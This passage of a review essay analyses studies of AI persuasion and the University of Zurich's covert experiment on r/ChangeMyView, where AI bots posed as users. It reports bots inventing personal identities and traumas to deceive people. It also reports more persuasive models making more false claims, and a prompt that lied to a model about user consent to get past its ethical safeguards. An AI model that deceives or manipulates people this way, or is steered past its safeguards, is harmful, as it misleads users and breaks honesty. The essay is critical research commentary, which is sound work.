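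The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much persuasion by text takes place between people who know each other, such as friends, or doctors and their patients, and that these relationships can make messages unusually effective. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested. Both points limit the claim that AI beats "expert humans". The study covers three kinds of skilled persuader, and all the canvassers came from one firm.

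Outside commentators most often object that the persuadees were paid volunteers. They had agreed to have a conversation, and the researchers accept that people who would not agree to one may respond differently. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), notes that the studies asked for 14 minutes of conversation and argues that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion at all. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can outdo seasoned fundraisers "at least in an experimental setting" but considers getting people's attention harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the models are superhuman persuaders on paper but denies that this carries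 over to the real world.

None of these critics disputes that the AI won. Paying the people being persuaded doesn't bias the comparison, because the AI and the human persuaders were randomly assigned partners from the same pool of volunteers. But it could make the AI's lead larger or smaller than it would be elsewhere. Someone paid to stay may read a 294-word message to the end, while an unpaid reader may stop after two lines. Stopping early would weaken the AI more than a debater who writes 54 words at a time.

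## Where the AI's advantage comes from

The AI systems that beat the debaters and canvassers wrote faster and at greater length than their opponents and gave more facts. They may also have sounded more confident, understood their partners better or appealed more to emotion. Most of the evidence suggests that the advantage came from the facts, although it doesn't fully separate the effect of giving more facts from the effect of writing more.

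### What made some models more persuasive than others

The largest body of evidence is the December 2025 *Science* study, which also tested personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. No humans acted as persuaders, so the study can show why one AI is more persuasive than another, but it offers only indirect evidence of why AI beats people.

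Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in people's attitudes. Developers' work on a model after that initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

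The researchers also trained models to persuade. Having open models imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made them almost no more persuasive. In a second method, which worked better, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, another model predicted how far each would shift the persuadee's opinion, and the software sent the most promising one. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for the open models and made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

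The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Each conversation used one of eight prompts. The most basic, an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible, shifted attitudes by 8.3 points. A prompt to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. The facts prompt also produced the most fact-checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

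Across the eight prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an estimated 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density, the number of such claims in a conversation, explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among models that companies had trained for release.

Most of the claims were true. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

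| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Facts prompt | +2.3 pp (all models, against the basic prompt) | −16 pp (newer GPT-4o, against other prompts) |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |

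The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift attitudes by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. A model instructed to keep supplying facts may run out of accurate ones, though the study didn't test this explanation.

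### Coaching the debaters

If the AI won by using better techniques, skilled people should be able to learn them. In Study 2 of the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the elite debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point.

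With coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. This implies a rise from about 3 claims to 4.6, compared with about 37 for the AI. The debaters' persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

This roughly matches the claim-density explanation, since 1.6 extra claims at 0.30 points each would be worth about half a point. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, which is more than the debaters gained, probably because the AI did slightly worse in Study 2.

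### Slowing the AI down

The same study also handicapped the AI. In Study 1, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message averaging 54 words, while the AI's far longer replies began almost at once. For Study 2, the researchers set targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message in some of the AI's conversations.

The delay was easy to impose, because software could pick a waiting time at random from a range around the target. Length was harder to control. Some models kept writing more than their instructions allowed, and others wrote less. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on what it had written so far:

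new target = (debaters' average − *p* × model's average so far) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose a model has completed a quarter of its conversations and averaged 63 words instead of 51. Its next target is (51 − 0.25 × 63) / 0.75 = 47 words. If it averages 47 for the rest of the study, its overall average will be 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

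The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. This is the best evidence for where the AI's lead over experts comes from, because the software randomly assigned persuadees to the slowed or unrestricted version. Persuadees stayed for about as many turns with both, so the slowed version wasn't less persuasive simply because people left sooner.

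However, the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Persuadees also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more humanlike. If people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, as Tomaino found, the slowed AI may have lost some of its persuasiveness because it seemed more human.

The slowed AI still shifted attitudes by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as randomly chosen crowd workers did in Study 1. Speed and length may therefore explain AI's lead over champion debaters, but not all of its lead over ordinary people.

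### Counting claims

Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Persuadees' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only slightly more than half as much. This pattern fits the explanation that the AI's advantage comes from the information it provides.

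Hackenburg and colleagues then compared average claim density with average persuasiveness across 13 conditions, some with AI persuaders and some with humans. Claim density predicted 89% of the variation between the conditions' averages (*R*² = 0.89). They used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. In a separate analysis of individual conversations, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of claims.

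The *R*² of 0.89 is high partly because averaging hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individual persuadees. Claim density would predict the result of a single conversation far less well. The figure also comes from very few conditions, at most five of which were groups of humans, and those groups differed in skill, preparation and pay as well as in how many facts they gave.

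The number of claims also tends to increase with length, but the tie in Study 2 suggests that length may matter separately. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive and wrote similar amounts, roughly 330 and 290 words per conversation (words per message multiplied by the number of turns). Yet the AI made about 12 claims and the debaters fewer than 5. Either word count predicts persuasion better than the number of claims in this comparison, or the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average.

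If claim density does matter, newer models have an advantage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the *Science* study, on 60 of the same issues. Its chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the rate in the *Science* study, probably because the model was newer.

### Fewer words, or no facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes closest to directly testing volume against content. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against it. With its standard instructions, GPT-4 reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Other versions each changed one feature of the conversation.

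In one version, the researchers asked GPT-4 to be as brief as it could while still persuading. It wrote about half as many words (588 instead of 1,226) and made about a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), but belief still fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as before. In another version, they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

Costello and colleagues point out that these comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points. At 0.30 points per claim, having 8.5 fewer claims should make the brief version about 2.5 points worse, which is far too small a difference to detect reliably. Even so, the result doesn't fit that rate well, because after adjusting for starting beliefs, the plausible range for the brief version ran from 1.5 points worse than the standard one to 6.9 points better.

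The conspiracy experiment therefore supports the idea that facts matter, but not that more facts are always better. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few specific pieces of supposed evidence, so one good answer may be enough. Political questions like raising the state pension age involve many separate considerations, so a longer list of facts may help more.

### Why more claims might persuade

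One explanation is that people learn of reasons they hadn't considered and adjust their opinion. Persuadees' ratings of how much they had learned suggest this. It would also explain why AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew the issue well.

Another possible explanation is that a long list of facts makes a persuader look knowledgeable, and people defer to apparent expertise without weighing each fact. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said it was an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but not humans. She suspects that people see humans as more fallible than machines. The 2026 contests cast some doubt on this difference, because the human groups that made more claims were also more persuasive. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an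 AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when participants thought it was a human expert.

A third possibility is that each claim is another chance to raise the one point that matters to a particular person. If every claim had a 5% chance of doing so, 12 claims would succeed with 46% of people (1 − 0.95¹²) and 37 claims with 85%. This would explain why extra claims seem to bring diminishing returns. But an AI that knew what mattered to someone should then raise that point much sooner, and personalization barely helped in the *Science* study.

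The first explanation seems most likely for political issues, but the evidence for it is mostly people's reports that they learned something. Researchers could test the second by giving people equally long lists of relevant and irrelevant facts.

### Sounding certain

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for Claude's win in their quiz. They counted words that express extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", as well as milder intensifiers, hedges, emotional tone and total words. They then estimated how much of Claude's lead ran through each feature:

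part of the lead = (how much more Claude used the feature) × (how much the feature went with compliance)

When the researchers analyzed all five features together, only words expressing extreme certainty made a statistically significant contribution. They concluded that Claude may have won partly by expressing more conviction.

Length may have contributed to Claude's lead in that analysis. Words of extreme certainty accounted for about 1.4 of the 7.9 points. The estimate for total words was 4.8 points, but it was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders, so there was little overlap in length, and the analysis could not easily separate the effect of writing more from the effect of being Claude.

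DeepSeek's results also give little support to the conviction explanation. DeepSeek used words of extreme certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, although these words were again associated with higher compliance. Liu and colleagues caution that their counts ignore context and that these words may stand in for other features of AI writing. One such feature could be factual claims, which their analysis didn't count.

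Sounding certain may also matter more in a quiz than in a political discussion. Someone unsure whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* can judge little except how sure the other person sounds, whereas a discussion of immigration leaves room for many arguments.

### Reading the listener

Good persuaders supposedly work out what the other person knows and wants, then choose their arguments accordingly. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did this.

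In one game, a persuader tries to get a partner to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the partner doesn't know four of them. The persuader has to be selective about which of the four to reveal, because learning two particular ones would lead the partner to choose the persuader's proposal, while learning all four would lead to a different choice.

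The persuader could see what the partner knew and valued in half the games, and had to ask in the rest. The partner was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values.

| Partner | o3, preferences hidden | Humans, preferences hidden | o3, preferences shown | Humans, preferences shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
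| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions per game than the human persuaders (4.7 compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5). When o3 had to persuade people who were playing a role and whose preferences were hidden, it asked only 0.4 questions per game but still won about half the time.

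So o3 could persuade people without finding out much about them first. This fits the claim-density results, since giving out many facts worked with people but failed with a bot that required the right ones. Judged by their assigned values, the people who played a role never chose worse than the bot would have after the same conversation, and in 19% of games they chose better, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

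The experiments with people were small, and Moore and colleagues excluded about 60% of the games, mostly because the partner's first choice didn't match their values. With preferences hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not significant in either experiment. Its jump from 43% to 94% when it knew the person's preferences is weak evidence that this knowledge helps a great deal, because the 94% comes from only 18 games and the jump was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusion rules. Newer models may be better than o3 at asking useful questions.

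### Stories and feelings

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that AI persuaders appeal more to logic, while people more often express support and trust. One might therefore expect humans to have an advantage in emotional appeals.

Emotional and moral approaches have worked poorly for AI. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (sympathetic listening and an exchange of experiences). None was as persuasive as the facts prompt, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

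When GPT-4 couldn't use evidence in the conspiracy experiment, it told more stories, used more analogies, and often asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11, but it lost most of its effect. Beliefs changed more in conversations where GPT-4 made greater use of evidence and credible sources, but not in those where it built more rapport, told more stories or appealed more to empathy.

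These results are about how well current AI uses such techniques. Unlike a canvasser, who can describe something that happened to them, an AI can only borrow or invent a story. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that AI is more persuasive than people because it is better at stirring feelings, at least when the aim is to change a political opinion.

### False claims that persuadees don't notice

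Since persuasive models made more false claims, the falsehoods might be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use made-up information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They took this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of trying to say more. The test was weak because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. In its summary of the study, the UK AI Security Institute also stresses that the findings don't imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones.

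False claims don't seem to be less persuasive than accurate ones. In the 2026 contests, counting only accurate claims lowered the *R*² from 0.89 to 0.75. If persuadees had ignored the false claims, leaving them out should have improved the prediction.

Persuadees were also very bad at noticing when their partner made things up. The correlation of 0.05 between the share of false claims and persuadees' suspicions means that one explained only about 0.25% (0.05²) of the variation in the other. There was no opponent to point out errors, and many claims were hard to check during a 14-minute chat, so a persuader lost almost nothing by being wrong.

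However, more persuasive AI doesn't have to be less accurate. In the 2026 contests, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. In the *Science* study, training open models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

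## The University of Zurich's hidden experiment on Reddit

The persuadees in the controlled trials had all signed up for a study, and most were paid. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuaders on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit, from accounts made to look like those of ordinary users. The researchers wanted to know whether laboratory results hold in real arguments.

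The team never published a full paper. Its results come mainly from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous draft, and from comments the team later posted on Reddit.

### How the forum works

r/ChangeMyView has about 3.8 million members. Every direct reply to a post has to challenge some part of the poster's view, while replies further down may agree with it. Posters can award a delta, the forum's mark for a comment that changed their view, to either kind of reply.

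A delta can mark a modest change of view. In one exchange reproduced in the draft, a poster argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. A commenter suggested raising pay for all teachers instead. The poster agreed that everyone's pay should be high enough to make the jobs competitive, and awarded a delta without saying the original idea was wrong.

The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-written text. Its volunteer moderators, who revealed the experiment in the announcement *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

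### From a new post to an AI comment

The team's software first screened new posts. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, to reject any post that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because the models writing the comments might lack information about them.

The software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three treatment arms, balancing the arms by topic and readability. In the generic arm, the models saw only the post. In the personalized arm, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the arm the team called "community aligned", the replies came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on past comments that had earned deltas.

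Another language model guessed the personal traits from the poster's last 100 posts and comments, using clues such as regional slang, mentions of college or retirement, and the political forums the person used. It could answer "unknown" for any trait. The prompt, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so the model should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, calls this a lie meant to get around the model's built-in ethical guidelines.

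For each post, the system produced 16 possible replies. In the generic and personalized arms, these came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. A language model compared the replies in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the software posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, with a target of about 15 minutes.

A researcher was supposed to read every comment before or shortly after it appeared. Under the analysis plan, which Munger quotes, the team would delete any comment that was ethically problematic or openly mentioned its AI origin, and drop the post from the study. A comment that revealed its AI origin would therefore not count as a failure to persuade.

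The review was not strict. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one bot that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, although the researchers maintained that none of the comments argued for harmful positions.

### The accounts and their invented lives

The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. Those accounts could still post, but other users couldn't see what they wrote. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be their combined total, because 1,783 comments over four months comes to about 15 a day. The researchers called the volume negligible on a forum with 7,000 posts a day.

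In the draft, the team stressed that users never raised suspicions about the comments and warned that networks of AI bots could "seamlessly blend into online communities". The shadow bans make this less alarming, because Reddit's systems stopped 62% of the accounts almost at once. Unlike readers, a platform can look at how an account behaves as well as what it writes.

The bots often claimed personal experience of the subject. One claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Others posed as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a bot that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder found one that claimed to have been a surrogate mother and used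 this to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy.

These identities were deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to make up a persona and share details of its past. He also quotes a comment in which a bot invented a Hispanic wife and half a dozen of her relatives and described the family's immigration history.

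After Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) measured how many claimed an identity in the first person. In *How Far Did They Go?*, they report that a language model labeled 657 of 1,532 comments (42.9%) as making such a claim. Some of these claims may be as mundane as working in tech. The researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

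The Decoder suggests that the invented identities belonged to the personalized arm, but the other arms probably used them too. If the three arms were about the same size, the personalized arm produced only about a third of the comments, which is less than the 42.9% that used invented identities.

About 75% of the bots' comments cited an outside source, such as a law or a research report, and 65% appealed to experience. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of the same forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority. The human comments came from different threads, so the comparison is rough. Jaidka and Ahmed also treat the bots as unusually adversarial because 93% of their comments disagreed with or corrected the poster, but the forum's rules require direct replies to do so.

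The frequent use of sources fits the evidence from the controlled trials that AI persuades largely by supplying information. The typical comment was also fairly long, at 226 words.

### The results in the draft

The team measured the share of comments that earned a delta. It also ranked each arm against people who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. It classified these users as experts if they had earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

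| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) | Rank among regular users | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% (13% to 25%) | 99.4th percentile | 98.2nd percentile |
| AI, generic | 16.8% (12% to 23%) | 98.7th percentile | 96.5th percentile |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% (5% to 14%) | 88.9th percentile | 75.4th percentile |
| Human baseline | 2.7% (2% to 3%) | – | – |

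The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They also wrote that the personalized arm was approaching "thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks", and that AI had surpassed every known benchmark of human persuasiveness. Their own ranking doesn't support the claim about benchmarks, since nearly 2% of the experts in that ranking had a higher rate than the best AI arm.

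The differences between the AI arms are the most trustworthy results, because the software assigned posts to them at random. The arm with personal information did 1.2 percentage points better than the one without it. With about 160 comments per arm, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the experiment provides no real evidence that personalization helped. This agrees with the larger trials, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a useful gain.

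Training on successful human comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive. The community-aligned arm scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. But one model wrote all the community-aligned replies, while three models shared the work in the other arms, so the lower score could have come from the training or from less variety among the 16 drafts. The moderators complained that using several models made the findings hard to interpret, and in this case they are right.

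### Which comments to count

The percentages in the draft cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team commented on, because the team discarded the 55% that were later deleted.

Other figures cover the whole experiment. The Decoder gives a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The number of deltas comes from the researchers, in a Reddit comment quoted in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Dividing one by the other gives

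137 / 1,783 = 7.7%

This is less than half the rate in the personalized arm. It is possible to reconcile the figures roughly. If the three arms were equally large, their average rate was (18.0 + 16.8 + 9.0) / 3 = 14.6%, which means that about 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. The rate then depends on which comments go into the denominator:

| Comments counted | Comments with a delta | Total | Rate | Multiple of the 2.7% human baseline |
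|---|---|---|---|---|
| On posts that stayed up | about 70 | 478 | 14.6% | 5.4 |
| On all posts in the draft, if none of the deleted ones led to a delta | about 70 | 1,061 | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| In the whole experiment | at most 137 | 1,783 | 7.7% | 2.8 |

A poster who deletes a post after ten minutes has hardly had a chance to be persuaded, which is a reason to leave that post out. But the researchers didn't explain whether they also left deleted posts out of the human baseline, so none of these rates is clearly the correct one. If they left them out, the fair comparison is 14.6% with 2.7%. If they kept them in, they held human commenters to a harsher standard than the AI, and the AI's true lead is closer to the one in the lower rows.

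The total of 1,783 may include comments that nobody could have rewarded because they came from shadow-banned accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive contains comments from 33 accounts, and only 13 accounts survived, so at least some of the shadow-banned ones did post. They report that individual accounts earned between 6 and 12 deltas. At that rate, the 13 surviving accounts could have earned all 137 deltas.

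It is also unclear why the total is so much higher than the 1,061 posts in the draft. Follow-up replies account for very little of the difference, because nearly every archived comment was in a different thread. The draft describes the experiment as still running, so some comments were probably posted after it was written.

Deleted posts also matter because the AI's comment may have influenced whether a post stayed up. Munger rightly calls this a textbook case of post-treatment bias (bias from selecting cases by something the treatment could have changed), and he argues that it might explain the entire effect. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that users of three large advice forums on Reddit deleted about half of their posts, so a high deletion rate is normal. But their reasons included receiving unhelpful or aggressive comments and deciding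 that the issue was resolved. On r/ChangeMyView, the first reason would remove some of the AI's failures from the data, and the second might remove some of its successes.

Munger's stronger claim doesn't hold up, at least for the AI's lead over the human baseline. Even if every deleted post counts as a failure for the AI, its success rate is still more than twice the human baseline. Deletion can therefore explain a large part of the reported lead, but not all of it.

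### What the comparison with human commenters can bear

The experiment had no arm in which posts received a human comment instead of an AI one. The researchers compared the AI's results with those of the forum's ordinary users, so the comparison lacks the random assignment that makes the controlled trials convincing. People choose which posts to answer and may pick subjects they know well or posts where they expect to win easily. The AI answered posts that had passed its filter, and the researchers didn't report limiting the human baseline to the same kind of post. It is hard to guess which side this favored.

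A comparison group of posts without bot comments would have helped a great deal in showing whether the bots changed any additional minds. Suppose that 40 of every 100 posters normally award a delta to someone. If 40 of every 100 also did so when a bot joined in, the AI would have changed no additional minds, and would only have received deltas that would otherwise have gone to people making similar points. The software was already assigning posts at random, so it could have set aside such a group with almost no extra work.

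The human baseline also includes people who wrote quick replies on their phones, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts and was posted early. The researchers reported that their results held after they adjusted for how soon a comment appeared, but they did not adjust for effort. Munger argues that the 99th-percentile ranking is meaningless because few people will spend enough time to write as much as a language model can.

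That goes too far, because the ranking is some evidence of how well a tireless bot does against ordinary users, which matters to anyone worried about bots on forums. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI argues better than a person trying equally hard, since champion debaters matched AI once Hackenburg and colleagues restricted how fast and how much it could write.

The AI's invented experiences are a more serious problem. Willison points out that the experiment may only show that debaters who can make up personal stories beat debaters who stick to the truth, whether they are people or machines. Human users of an anonymous forum can lie too, but presumably most of them don't invent a new biography for every discussion. A good comparison would have included an arm in which the AI could not claim a personal identity. Researchers could partly make up for this by using the archive to check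 whether comments with an invented identity earned more deltas than those without one. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, so their work doesn't answer this question.

Other people's use of AI could have made the experiment understate the AI's lead. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) notes that the analysis assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. If some people were, and it made them more persuasive, the "human" baseline is too high. Some of the posters may also have been bots, and forum members asked how the researchers could know that they had persuaded people at all.

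Finally, deltas depend on who awards them. People come to r/ChangeMyView because they accept that their opinion may be wrong, so a rate of 17% there would be a poor predictor of how often an argument under a news article changes someone's mind. This affects human and AI commenters alike, so it doesn't bias the comparison. However, the way the team counted deltas probably favored the humans, because it credited a human comment with a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion beneath it, even one given to somebody else's follow-up.

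The figures make it likely that the bots earned deltas more often than the average commenter. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding agrees with laboratory experiments. An estimate that the bots earned deltas at two and a half times the average commenter's rate is about as defensible as an estimate of five times, and neither shows how much of the lead came from better arguments rather than from more effort and false biographies.

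### Disclosure and complaint

In April 2024, the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received an ethics application for four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization, one of which involved bots on forums. The faculty's ethics committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers didn't follow it.

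According to the moderators, the committee had reviewed a study of arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalized arguments and specially trained models without consulting it again. The draft still describes the study as having the committee's approval.

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They admitted breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They now wanted to tell the forum's users what had happened. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the negative reaction. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused both.

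The moderators then filed a complaint with the university. They wanted a public apology, an internal review of how the study had been approved, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a community. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said the forum had often helped researchers who asked first.

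The ethics committee replied that it had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. But it had no legal power to stop publication, and the university didn't think it should. In the university's view, the project had produced important insights at minimal risk.

### Legal demands and withdrawal

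On 26 April, after more than a month of private exchanges, the moderators told the forum about the experiment and listed the 13 accounts that were still active. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team.

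The researchers at first defended themselves, arguing in a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* that the potential benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Within days of the announcement, however, the university told reporters that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. They later offered the community a "full and deeply felt apology" and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data. They remained anonymous, and one told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

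According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterward, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, which suggests that the university still considered the principal investigator answerable to it. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users but first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible, and she had not yet opened a formal investigation.

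The university announced a further internal review of how it had assessed the study. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have published the findings. Reddit did not specify its legal demands when it announced them, and it is unclear what became of them. In response to the experiment, the company refined its tools for detecting fake accounts and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), increased its efforts to verify that users are human.

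The decision not to publish also makes the results harder to check. The released archive doesn't show which arm or model produced each comment, so nobody outside the team can use it to recalculate the rates in the draft or count how many of the invented identities came from the personalized arm.

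## Whether people may be tested without their knowledge

The Zurich researchers decided that asking Reddit users for consent would ruin their experiment. Codes of research ethics sometimes let researchers study people without telling them, but only under certain conditions. Much of the dispute is about whether this experiment could have met those conditions.

### What the codes allow

The Common Rule governs research on people that US federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. It did not bind the Zurich team, but it is a useful standard because its tests are explicit. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, requires researchers to get informed consent in advance. An institutional review board, the committee that approves such studies, can generally waive consent only if all of these conditions hold:

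- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do the study without it.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants will learn more afterward, whenever that is appropriate.

"Minimal risk" means that harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. Since a study has to meet every condition, a very important result cannot make up for a serious risk. Even when the risk is minimal, the board also has to find it reasonable given the value of the knowledge.

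The rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults, such as online games, from most of its requirements. If the researchers mislead participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed in advance to be unaware or misled, though they need not be told what the deception is.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, gives a similar list in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), but she is stricter about what happens afterward. She says researchers should tell participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask for consent, and let people withdraw their data. She would also require permission from whoever is responsible for the community, just as researchers ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

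Guidelines for internet research mostly cover reading what people have posted. Bruckman's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Online* (2002) allows researchers to analyze posts without consent if the posts are in an official public archive that needs no password, no site policy forbids it, and the topic is not highly sensitive. Otherwise, researchers typically need consent. *Internet-mediated research*, guidance from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, lists when deception is justifiable as one of the field's dilemmas but does not resolve it. It says researchers should follow the rules of the sites they use, as long as those rules are lawful and ethical.

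The public nature of the forum is a weak defense because the Zurich team read people's posts and also replied to change their minds. Under the Common Rule, those replies would count as interacting with human subjects.

### The case for covert tests

The argument for testing people covertly has four premises:

1. Hostile actors can already use AI to persuade people who don't know they are talking to a machine.
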